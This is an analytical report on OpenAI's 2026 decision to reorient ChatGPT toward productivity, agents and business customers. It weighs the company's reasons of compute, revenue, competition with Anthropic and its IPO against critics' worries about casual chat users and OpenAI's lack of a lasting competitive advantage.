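# What OpenAI's 2026 shift to productivity meant for consumer ChatGPT

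## What OpenAI told its staff in March 2026

ChatGPT is an artificial-intelligence chatbot that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022, and two months later it had 100 million monthly users. Most people use it for free. They use it for help with school essays, recipes, letters to landlords, symptoms, computer code and idle questions, without having to choose a subject first.

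In March 2026 OpenAI's leaders told staff that coding, business customers and work tasks would take priority over the company's other products. Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, said that ChatGPT would become "a productivity tool". This productivity shift raised an obvious worry for people who used ChatGPT mainly to talk, and Simo's reported remarks hardly mention them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that Simo moved to a part-time advisory role in July after a chronic illness worsened.

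### ChatGPT and its side products

Two weeks before the staff meeting, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment. The February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly active users, meaning people who use it at least once in a week. More than 50 million people paid for a consumer subscription, roughly one for every eighteen weekly users, and there were also over 9 million paying business users. The announcement said people used ChatGPT to "learn, write, plan, and build", all of which could be done for work or in their free time. By the end of September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion.

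OpenAI began by selling to programmers. Its first commercial product, released in 2020, was a service that let developers and businesses build on its models (Tech Brew, *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one*, 2026). ChatGPT's success then drew the company towards the general public, and in 2025 it announced new products in quick succession. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) gives dates for most of them. In May OpenAI announced a line of consumer devices with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, and bought his company. In September it launched Sora, a video-generating app, and Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods without leaving ChatGPT, and it announced plans for a jobs platform. In October it released the Atlas web browser, which had ChatGPT in a sidebar. OpenAI was also preparing an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversation, and in January 2026 it announced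 ChatGPT Health, for questions that draw on a user's own medical records.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared this to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company. *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (The Decoder, 2026) summarises what current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal, which was that the strategy was hard to follow and that compute often moved between teams at short notice. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. No leading AI company has as much of it as it would like, so the compute Sora used to make videos was unavailable to ChatGPT.

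The March 2026 plan depended on people using agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using apps, files or websites, instead of only answering. OpenAI first offered its chat users an agent mode in 2025, and The Decoder relays a report that it lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for. Most of those who tried it seem to have gone back to chatting, though the evidence is thin (a single report, without figures), and agents have improved a great deal since.

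### The code red of December 2025

The March plan was OpenAI's second change of priorities in under four months. The first had put the chatbot on top.

On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Red is the highest level on OpenAI's internal scale of urgency, above orange and yellow, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Altman had already declared, or let others declare, a code orange over ChatGPT's quality. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, had drawn complaints that it felt colder than its predecessors, helped less with simple tasks and was too cautious. In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025).

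Altman called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which did not specify the fixes. The Journal, which saw the memo, gave more detail. According to the summary of its report in Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*, Altman wanted ChatGPT to offer better personalisation, be faster and more reliable, and answer a wider range of questions. MacRumors adds image generation to the list. People notice these things when they use ChatGPT for ordinary conversation, and answering a wider range of questions would have made it even more of a general-purpose chatbot.

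To free people for this, Altman delayed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and agents for health and shopping. Bloomberg, citing The Information, describes the delayed work more broadly as autonomous agents. In his memo, quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman called it "a critical time for ChatGPT". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Fortune's conference on 9 December that the company was pushing to improve chosen areas of its models faster.

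OpenAI may not have kept strictly to this. Tech Brew observed in March that launches seemed to have continued at the same pace. ChatGPT Health appeared in January, and the postponed adverts were on the free version by March.

Simo's own plans for 2026 also went beyond better conversation. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, she argued that AI models could do far more than most people got out of them, and that OpenAI's goal for the year was to close that gap. ChatGPT would grow from a chatbot into a more personal "super assistant". She made this argument before March, when OpenAI told its staff which uses it wanted people to take up.

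### The meeting, the transcript and the memo

Simo spoke to the whole staff in the second week of March. The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting on 16 March, and most later coverage is based on that article. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quotes her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She said the company had to "nail productivity in general and particularly productivity on the business front".

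Simo used "side quest", a video-game term for an optional mission away from the main story, for projects that distracted OpenAI from its main business. She does not seem to have said which projects she meant. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026), which could not verify the Journal's report, she told staff that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still looking at what to deprioritise and that staff would hear in the coming weeks. Journalists compiled most of the lists of side quests that soon appeared. Tech Brew's list included Atlas, which within days turned out to be part of the main plan, and the adult mode, which Tech Brew described as "very much still on". Rumage wrote in April that Simo had applied the label to Sora and the adult mode, but the label was easy to attach by then because OpenAI had dropped Sora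 and indefinitely paused the adult mode.

Accounts also differ on how much she wanted to cut the side quests. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI would pause all of them. The Information's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, a column by Martin Peers that draws on the outlet's reporting of the meeting, says she told staff to "cut down on" them. The second wording is consistent with much of what OpenAI continued to do afterward.

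Simo gave competition from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as the reason. Anthropic had won over programmers with Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and was winning over other office workers with Cowork, an agent for general tasks. Simo called its success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", though she doubted the sense of "declaring codes for everything". In December, OpenAI had focused on improving the chatbot in response to Google. It now wanted to improve its standing with developers and companies, and its priorities included agents, which Altman had earlier held back for the chatbot's sake. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, titled his note of 22 March "OpenAI re-re-refocuses".

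On Tuesday 17 March, the broadcaster CNBC reported on a partial transcript of the same meeting. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*, Simo said OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity uses and would convert its customers into high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". The remarks that other outlets relayed from the Journal's first report had not covered what would happen to ChatGPT. CNBC also reported that OpenAI might sell shares to the public before the end of the year.

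Simo's plan for ordinary customers was to make ChatGPT a "productivity tool" so that they would become "high-compute users". A productivity tool is software that people open to get a piece of work done. A high-compute user is someone whose tasks need much more computing than ordinary chat and who is therefore more likely to pay. For example, having an agent read a folder of invoices, check them against a bank statement and build a spreadsheet takes far more computing than asking how long to boil an egg, because the model has to work through many steps. The person with the invoices also has a better reason to pay, since the result saves them an afternoon's work.

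Simo spoke of converting OpenAI's existing customers, not of giving them up in favour of businesses. The plan depended on people who asked ChatGPT everyday questions, such as how to boil an egg. She said nothing on record about those who would not convert, though a person can be content for years with a chatbot that just answers questions. The transcript, as CNBC reported it, doesn't show whether OpenAI meant to keep serving such people well, at low cost and perhaps with adverts, or regarded them as failed conversions.

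Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and the product it most wanted to build on, was still far smaller than ChatGPT. Simo said it had a little over two million weekly users in mid-March, a figure repeated in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. That is about one for every 450 people using ChatGPT. The number had roughly quadrupled since January, which helps explain the excitement. But The Decoder guessed that only a low single-digit percentage of Codex use was for anything other than coding, which would mean very few people were yet using it as the general work tool Simo had in mind.

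On Thursday 19 March the Journal published a second report, on a memo in which Simo told employees that OpenAI had spread itself "across too many apps and stacks". (A stack is the set of software layers an app runs on, and two apps with separate stacks need two teams to maintain them.) In a passage that Neowin quotes, she wrote that this fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted. She planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into a single desktop "superapp", with agents that could work on a user's own computer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would temporarily lead the overhaul.

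Simo publicly confirmed this report, which she had not done for the remarks at the meeting. In a post on X, reproduced by TechSpot, she wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and refocus, and that when a new bet such as Codex starts to work, they should "double down" and avoid distractions. The post and the quoted parts of the memo are both about OpenAI's difficulty in running many products at once, and neither mentions a threat to chat. According to the report carried in longform.social's *OpenAI's desktop superapp* (2026), the merger covered only the desktop and the mobile app would stay as it was, which was reassuring for people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones.

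### What the press added

The same report has a headline about whether this was "the end of ChatGPT as we know it", and it opens with the reporter's own description of a move away from the consumer market. That description may be a fair guess about where a company's attention goes when it puts coding and business first, but it doesn't fit well with the mobile app staying unchanged.

Other outlets also went further than Simo. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* described the new strategy as business and productivity "to the exclusion of all else". Gizmodo added the exclusion, and Simo's "productivity in general" is broader than business, since students and people planning a house move also want to get things done. eMarketer's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* predicted fewer experimental features for consumers and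 expected people who made videos or music for fun to move to specialist companies. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Tech Brew that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly "serve as a funnel to enterprise". Simo had described a similar kind of conversion, but she spoke of turning customers into heavier users rather than leading them to a different product. Tech Brew concluded that the opposite could also happen, and that OpenAI might put more work into the core of ChatGPT if it had fewer distractions.

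A week later, on 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and stepped back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT. Axios, in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), concluded that OpenAI was "retreating on multiple consumer fronts at once". That describes the two decisions accurately, but it is weaker evidence of a retreat from conversation, because the video app and the checkout were additions around the chatbot. These decisions take nothing away from someone who wants to ask ChatGPT about a rash or argue with it about a novel, and they might free some compute for its answers.

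The most sweeping version of the story, that ChatGPT would stop being an app for talking about "everything", is an interpretation of the news and does not appear in Simo's reported words. The word did appear in the coverage, but it referred to the number of products OpenAI was building, not the subjects a user could raise. Peers wrote that OpenAI had given up its "everything everywhere all at once" strategy, and Tech Brew described the company's tendency to "do everything all at once". In June, an OpenAI product executive used the word to promise more, describing a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life, be it personally or at work", in an interview quoted by TechSpot.

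Still, a company can let conversation decline without announcing a ban on small talk. OpenAI could have cut general conversation outright, by removing the chat box or having ChatGPT refuse questions unrelated to work. It could have demoted it, keeping the chat box but giving agents the best place in the app, the newest models and the larger share of the compute. Or it could have built the productivity tool while maintaining or improving the chatbot. Simo's remarks in March are compatible with the second and third possibilities, and they do not strictly rule out the first. Which of the three did OpenAI do over the following nine months?

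## OpenAI's case for turning ChatGPT into a productivity tool

OpenAI's executives made their case for the productivity shift piecemeal, in staff meetings, interviews and talks with investors. They argued, roughly, that OpenAI has too little compute for everything it would like to offer, so every product takes capacity from another. In their account, most Codex users pay, unlike most ChatGPT users, and Anthropic, with fewer products, was winning the business customers who spend most. They also argued that everyday users would gain from the shift, because a single assistant that can act for people, booking a trip as well as suggesting where to go, is as useful at home as in an office.

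### Scarce compute

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030 (Ghaffary and Lipschultz 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). By June it had halted plans for data centres in Britain and Norway, which Nolan describes as a retreat from expensive commitments (2026, *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*). Money therefore seems to be one limit on OpenAI's compute. In the autumn the company sought an investment from the United Arab Emirates that would come with an option to lease new computing capacity in the region (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

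The compute shortage is a good reason to drop a product, and a video app is an obvious candidate. The shortage is a weaker reason to prioritize agents over chat. Agents use far more compute, so moving people from chat to agents makes the shortage worse unless agents bring in enough money to pay for more capacity.

### Who pays

In February, only about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users had a consumer subscription. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* points out that the cost of serving the hundreds of millions of others weighs on OpenAI's margins. OpenAI has far fewer business customers, but each brings in much more revenue. In early June, the Financial Times reported that its 2 million business customers supplied roughly 40% of its revenue, and that their share could reach 50% by the end of the year (summarised in Goria, 2026, *OpenAI readies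 ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*).

OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter. If 40% came from businesses, each business customer brought in roughly $1,300 over those three months, while everyone else brought in about $4.50 per weekly user, based on February's count of 900 million. A business customer may be a firm with thousands of staff, so these figures don't compare one person with another, but the gap helps explain why a finance department would want more business customers.

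Codex was meant to attract them. It had a little over two million weekly users in mid-March and more than five million by early June, according to Goria. In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, showed staff a figure of 20 million. That was one for every sixty of the 1.2 billion people who were using ChatGPT each week by the end of September, against one for every 450 in March. (The last jump may flatter Codex a little. OpenAI had put it inside the ChatGPT desktop app in July, where people who would never have looked for a coding tool could come across it.)

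User counts don't show how many of these people paid, and the rapid growth could include many who were only trying Codex out. The revenue figures are a better test. Friar told an investor conference on 8 September that revenue from businesses had grown 32% from June to July, while OpenAI's overall annualised revenue grew 20% (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 4 November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that most of the company's revenue now came from business customers, so it had reached the 50% mark before the end of the year. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) names Codex as a key driver of the growth. According to a Chinese report, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), sales to businesses had overtaken consumer sales during the third quarter.

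Consumer revenue doesn't seem to have shrunk as business revenue grew. If businesses supplied 40% of revenue in June, Friar's two growth rates imply that the rest grew by about 12% that month. That is fast, and it counts against the idea that OpenAI could gain business customers only by losing consumers.

Higher revenue has not made OpenAI profitable. Its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* cites a Financial Times report that put the third-quarter loss at about $13.5 billion. The loss shrank relative to revenue, from about $1.84 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.35 in the third, although the third-quarter figure includes shares given to staff and the earlier ones may not. High-compute users pay more but also cost more to serve, and the published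 figures don't show how much OpenAI earns from them after paying for the compute.

### Anthropic's lead with businesses

Ramp, a company that tracks corporate spending, publishes an index of the share of American businesses that pay for each AI company's products. In May 2026 the index put Anthropic at 34.4% and OpenAI at 32.3%, the first time Anthropic had been ahead. Nolan attributes the reversal largely to Claude Code. The gap in revenue was much larger than the gap in customer numbers.

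| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | loss of $12.3 billion | small profit |
| Operating result, third quarter | loss of about $13.5 billion | loss of $567 million |
| Revenue run rate | about $50 billion (end of September) | over $65 billion (end of July) |

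A run rate takes the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, and projects it over a year. A café that takes in $10,000 in June has a run rate of $120,000, even if it sells less in winter. OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion would mean that it took in about $4.2 billion in September. Its actual revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, and Radar Digital gives its estimate for all of 2026 as $35 billion. The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds what it has earned, which is one reason AI companies like to quote the figure.

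Run rates can also mislead when two companies count revenue differently. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference was mostly due to accounting. Cloud companies resell AI models to their own customers, and a developer can count the full price of such a sale or only its own share. OpenAI's investors had tried to apply Anthropic's method, which treats these sales differently, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*.

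Much of Anthropic's lead could come from this difference in method. The investors estimated that OpenAI's September run rate would have been close to $70 billion on Anthropic's method, more than Anthropic reported for July. Anthropic had two more months to grow, so it was probably still ahead by September, but by much less than in the table.

OpenAI did at least stop falling behind Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter and Anthropic's by about 47%, down from more than 140% in the quarter before. OpenAI expected its revenue run rate, calculated by its own method, to reach $70 billion at the end of the year, mainly through sales to businesses.

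Nolan attributes Anthropic's success to one very good product. A short product list may have helped Anthropic build it, but a company with a long list could have built a good coding tool too, so this doesn't show that Anthropic won because it had fewer products. OpenAI's recovery is just as hard to attribute to focus, since The Straits Times credits new models and aggressive price cuts as well as the greater attention to agents. The price cuts are also a warning about the business market, where companies had grown more careful about AI spending and some had moved work to cheaper models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download and run.

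### The share offering

OpenAI was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and some of the shift looks designed to appeal to investors. According to Nolan, the planned superapp was partly meant to persuade them that OpenAI was more than a chatbot company. Revenue from businesses is also easy to show them.

CNBC said in its report on the March meeting that OpenAI might list in the fourth quarter of 2026. On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially, sending draft documents to the American market regulator without publishing them. Anthropic had done the same a week earlier. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. *OpenAI files IPO paperwork, eyes stock market debut* (Oelofse, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's debut could come as early as September, but OpenAI said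 that it had not decided and that "it may be a while".

OpenAI's IPO soon looked further off. Sam Altman told staff to expect an offering "within the next year", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He said that progress on AI that improves itself might be a reason to stay private, but that the need for capital to build compute might be a reason to go public sooner. At the end of June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed the possible delay to Altman holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

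In September Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the technology, and the fears were real enough. But Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wondered whether apocalyptic fears were easier to talk about than present concerns. One of OpenAI's present concerns was fundraising. In September it set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and by early November it had received about $11 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising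 Continues* gave the first half of 2027 as the new date.

The offering probably explains some of the hurry in March, and some of the packaging, better than it explains the direction. If it had been the reason for the shift, one would expect OpenAI to ease off once the date had slipped by several months. Instead, OpenAI released the rebuilt app in July, after the delay was already in the news, and in November Brockman still wanted to join Codex more closely to ChatGPT.

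Postponing the offering removed a deadline but left most of the pressure on OpenAI, because it still needed capital. Friar called the offering "a milestone, another fundraise", and a company losing more than $12 billion a quarter has to convince someone to cover the loss whether or not it is publicly traded. Private investors look at the same figures as public ones, and some of OpenAI's were unsettled in August by how far its results lagged behind Anthropic's.

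### One assistant for home and work

The reasons so far explain why OpenAI would sell to businesses, but not what the shift would do for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners or talk through a quarrel. OpenAI's only answer for that person is the claim that a single assistant serves private life as well as work. The main advocate of this claim was Thibault Sottiaux, who had run Codex. In 2026 OpenAI promoted him to oversee its core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had been head of ChatGPT, moved to a job selling to industries.

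In June Sottiaux told Fortune that the company wanted to turn ChatGPT into a more personal assistant, one that remembers what its users care about and improves as it learns from them. Ultimately a single agent would deal with quick questions and long tasks in the same place. He gave the examples of planning a complicated trip and then booking it, and of making a small app to help a user's child learn trigonometry. His name for this was "personal AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of the mental work a person can.)

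He didn't see a hard divide between consumers and companies, because "the technology doesn't look that different". An agent preparing a sales report or planning a holiday, he said, needs the right information about the person's situation, the right tools and a safe way of acting. He said Codex had become general enough to do both, and that OpenAI wanted to bring it into ChatGPT for "a very broad user base".

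This argument is better than the phrase "productivity tool" suggests. The trip and the trigonometry on Sottiaux's list are not office work, and many people who would never buy business software have forms to fill in and appointments to move. The list also includes quick questions, so he was not proposing to get rid of them. People who only chat could also benefit indirectly, if a model that is better at following long, muddled instructions is also better at following a conversation.

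OpenAI had already tried this with Operator, an earlier agent that could browse websites and fill in forms, but it largely failed to catch on. Sottiaux blamed the models, which weren't ready. OpenAI often had to confine Operator to a restricted environment because it made mistakes when it had more freedom to buy things for people. He said newer models could use many more tools, cope with ambiguous instructions and safely have wider permissions. That is plausible, and agents did improve enormously in 2026. But the report that ChatGPT's agent mode had lost most of its users gave a different reason: nobody knew what it was for. Better models would make agents more reliable but might do little to solve that problem, because people who have never thought of delegating an errand are unlikely to start until somebody shows them one worth delegating.

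There are also doubts about the single app. All-purpose apps such as WeChat are part of daily life in China and much of Southeast Asia, but Western companies have mostly failed to copy them, partly because people in Europe and the United States are used to switching between specialised apps. Sottiaux said he had something more personal in mind than a copy of WeChat. Large companies tend to distrust platforms marketed as doing everything and prefer tools made for their own industry. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since in September it announced a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms. Its products for home and work may well use the same underlying technology, but they can still become different, and OpenAI can give one more attention than the other.

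The most serious difficulty comes from the rest of OpenAI's case. If compute is scarce and an agent uses far more of it than a chat does, the reasons for seeking paying customers are also reasons to limit how much free users can use the agent. Sottiaux's argument shows that an everyday user could benefit from a capable agent, but not that OpenAI can afford to give one to more than a billion people, most of them on the free version. In his Fortune interview, he made no promise about how much of it they would get.

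OpenAI's best reply would be that selling to companies pays for everyone else. Businesses already help cover the cost of free chat, and with more money OpenAI could offer free users more. It would have some reason to do so, because the plan Fidji Simo described in March relied on turning existing users into paying ones, and most of them start on the free version. But that is a reason to look after the people OpenAI expects to start paying. For someone who will never pay and only wants to talk, the benefit depends on what OpenAI chooses to do with the money.

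## The critics' case: everyday users lose, and focus settles little

Critics of the productivity shift made two separate complaints. Some thought OpenAI would concentrate on work that pays and put little effort into casual conversation. Others were more concerned about the company, and argued that dropping side quests would not give OpenAI anything that rivals such as Anthropic and Google lacked. Either complaint could be right without the other, since OpenAI could, for example, neglect casual chat and still prosper.

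### "Chat is dead"

In early June the Financial Times reported on OpenAI's plans to overhaul ChatGPT, citing more than a dozen current and former employees. An unnamed senior employee told the paper that "chat is dead."

The remark soon drew more attention than the plans. Ars Technica's *Chat is dead* (2026) is the FT's article under a new headline, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* attributed one person's words to the whole company. The FT had presented the remark as a sign that people at OpenAI increasingly expected agents, rather than chatbots that answer questions, to be the future of AI. In that context, it sounds like a view about where growth will come from rather than a plan to remove the chat box. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler, in *Chat is dead*, noted that nothing else in the FT's article suggested chat was going away, and thought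 "it would be wild for the company to cede the chatbot ground".

The FT reported that OpenAI planned to add prompts and features to ChatGPT that would direct users towards coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com. It would drop the prompts once its models could infer what a user wanted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s planned ‘superapp’ gets closer as one employee says ‘chat is dead’* (2026) described the result as a gateway that might lead free users to paid products. For users who only want to talk, a few unwanted suggestions are annoying but not a loss.

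The more serious worry is about what happens behind the chat box. Critics rarely spelled the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI has too little compute, and too few good engineers, for everything it wants to do.
2. It gives both first to the products that earn the most.
3. Casual conversation earns little, because most people who chat pay nothing.
4. So casual conversation gets what is left.

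In arguing for the shift, OpenAI accepts that compute is scarce and that chat earns little. The second point is easier to dispute, because OpenAI also hopes to turn some of its free users into paying ones. It also matters how much compute chat still gets. Suppose chat's share of OpenAI's compute fell from 60% to 30% while the total tripled. Chat would have lost its priority but would still have 50% more compute than before.

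Some users thought they noticed the change. In March the journalist Byron Acohido (2026), in *MY TAKE*, compared ChatGPT to Microsoft Office and complained that it no longer went along with him when he tried to write in an unconventional voice. He wrote, "It used to follow. Now it leads you back." His complaint describes well what chat users might lose when a company tunes its models for office work. But Acohido was describing the past several months, so most of the change he noticed came before the March meeting. People who used ChatGPT to talk or to think through problems complained again in July, about the rebuilt app, and in November, about the shared usage limit.

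OpenAI's own documentation offers the critics better evidence. In the autumn, its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes*, which are for companies and universities, listed a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as available "in Work and Codex, not Chat". OpenAI recommended the model for writing, among other things, and plenty of people write in Chat. This is only one model, but reserving it for the agents is what one would expect if OpenAI put chat second.

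OpenAI's executives more or less replied to this worry in the same FT article. Thibault Sottiaux repeated his promise of a personal agent for home and work, and added, "When you’re in the car, you can talk to it." Alex Embiricos, who runs OpenAI's products for businesses, expected there would one day be "a single entity that I can talk to" instead of many separate brands. So both expected people to keep talking to ChatGPT, but mainly to give it things to do. Someone who argues with ChatGPT about a novel doesn't want it to do anything afterwards. In its July launch announcement for the Work agent, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI promised to "move beyond answering questions to getting real work done". That wording was unfortunate for users who only wanted answers to their questions.

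Two changes OpenAI made in August answer the critics more strongly than anything its executives said. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, it stopped limiting text-only conversations for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. It also adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, for everyday conversation on the more expensive plans. OpenAI would have had little reason to make either change if it had given up on chat.

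### Nothing more durable than a model

The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) made the second complaint within a week of the first reports. He saw the previous year's side projects as OpenAI's experiments to find "something more durable than a commodity model".

Evans thinks the best AI models are commodities, even though they are extremely hard to make. Buyers treat a commodity, such as wheat or petrol, as much the same whoever makes it, so sellers compete mainly on price. He compares the models to computer chips, where fewer companies could keep up with each generation. The difficulty keeps newcomers out, but it doesn't protect OpenAI from Google or Anthropic, which can make models as good as its own. A social network or a device might have protected it, because people don't like leaving their friends or replacing something they have paid for. If Evans is right, OpenAI stopped looking for such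 protection before it had found any. He wrote that it was still unclear what the company's competitive advantage could be.

He also doubted that a general tool was the right thing to sell. While writing the same note, he asked ChatGPT for a figure from the US Postal Service's press releases that he had already found himself in five minutes. ChatGPT gave him the figure for the financial year instead of the calendar year, then an estimate, and produced the right number only after he had corrected it three times. His main point is that users can't tell beforehand which tasks will go wrong, and sometimes can't tell afterwards either. Models have improved a good deal since March, but that point doesn't depend on how often they fail. He thinks companies should find tasks that a model does reliably and build a separate product around each. That is close to the opposite of one app for everything,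 and companies other than OpenAI could build the products.

Events since March fit this argument fairly well. OpenAI's sales to businesses grew very quickly, but commodities can sell well too, and OpenAI's price cuts suggest that customers were comparing prices. The leading products also became more alike. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the FT that OpenAI used to take big risks while Anthropic tried to make money first, and that the two were converging because "investors care more about money than dreams". In September Anthropic put its chatbot and its Cowork agent into one interface, and in November OpenAI began to do the same with Chat and Work (Sunil, 2026, *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work*).

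OpenAI disputed that it was losing the business market. According to Evans, it said that Ramp, whose figures showed Anthropic gaining, was extrapolating from a "kid’s lemonade stand to the global lemon market". Evans said he had wondered about the sample too. OpenAI's closest answer to the criticism that it lacks a lasting advantage is again the personal agent. An assistant that has learned about someone's family, habits and work over several years would be a nuisance to replace, even if a rival's model were slightly better.

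Siegler compared that possibility to the way employees began bringing their own phones to work, and wondered whether people would come to rely on a personal AI so much that they'd want to use it at the office too. If they do, OpenAI's huge chat audience is an advantage that Anthropic can't easily match, and neglecting that audience would be bad business.

He did not oppose the overhaul. He granted that "something had to change" and said that "Anthropic is attacking the business while Google is attacking the usage". Google had just announced 900 million monthly users for its Gemini app. ChatGPT had passed a billion, by one report, about six months later than OpenAI had reportedly hoped. He worried that a consumer product nearly everyone understood might become a business product that was hard to describe. He compared ChatGPT's name to Kleenex, a brand name people use for the product itself.

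The research firm Forrester, which advises companies on technology, also thought OpenAI had to keep consumers interested. Its 2026 survey found that 47% of American adults who go online used ChatGPT. But Forrester's *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* predicts that usefulness alone won't keep them, and that habit, memory and comfort with familiar apps will matter more. Forrester liked the idea of agents for everyday tasks, and wanted OpenAI to combine them with "content, commerce, and community". This is awkward for OpenAI, which had given up Sora, with its social feed, and Instant Checkout in March. (They may of course have been poor versions of a good idea.)

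Forrester also argues that whoever first automates the "dull, expensive middle" of a company's operations becomes very hard to remove, which could give OpenAI a lasting advantage in business. This is probably the best answer to Evans, better than OpenAI's own. But Forrester also advises companies to avoid long contracts and keep it easy to switch, and warns that OpenAI could end up like BlackBerry, which helped create the smartphone market and then lost it. If Forrester's clients take this advice, OpenAI's business customers may be no more loyal than its everyday users.

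In July, Casey Newton raised a different doubt, about whether OpenAI would stay focused at all. On the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, Fidji Simo told staff that she was giving up her full-time role. In Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Simo's exit left both the company's focus and its organisation chart "in flux". He listed others who had left in 2026, including the recently returned head of enterprise sales and Joanne Jang, who had led work on how OpenAI's models behave. The organisation chart was certainly in flux, but the focus seems to have been steadier, because Greg Brockman stuck to the plan after taking over Simo's product teams. He had taken them over when she went on medical leave in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. Newton also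 reported that the new GPT-5.6 models had been warmly received, so the departures had not obviously hurt the work.

### The talk show

On 2 April, about three weeks after Simo had warned staff about side quests, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live talk show about technology companies that runs for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays started it in late 2024. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* puts the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

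Some people took the news that OpenAI had bought the talk show TBPN for a late April Fool's joke, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) called the deal surprising because OpenAI had just shelved Sora to focus on coding tools. The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* reported that Simo had led the purchase herself after a series of public relations stumbles.

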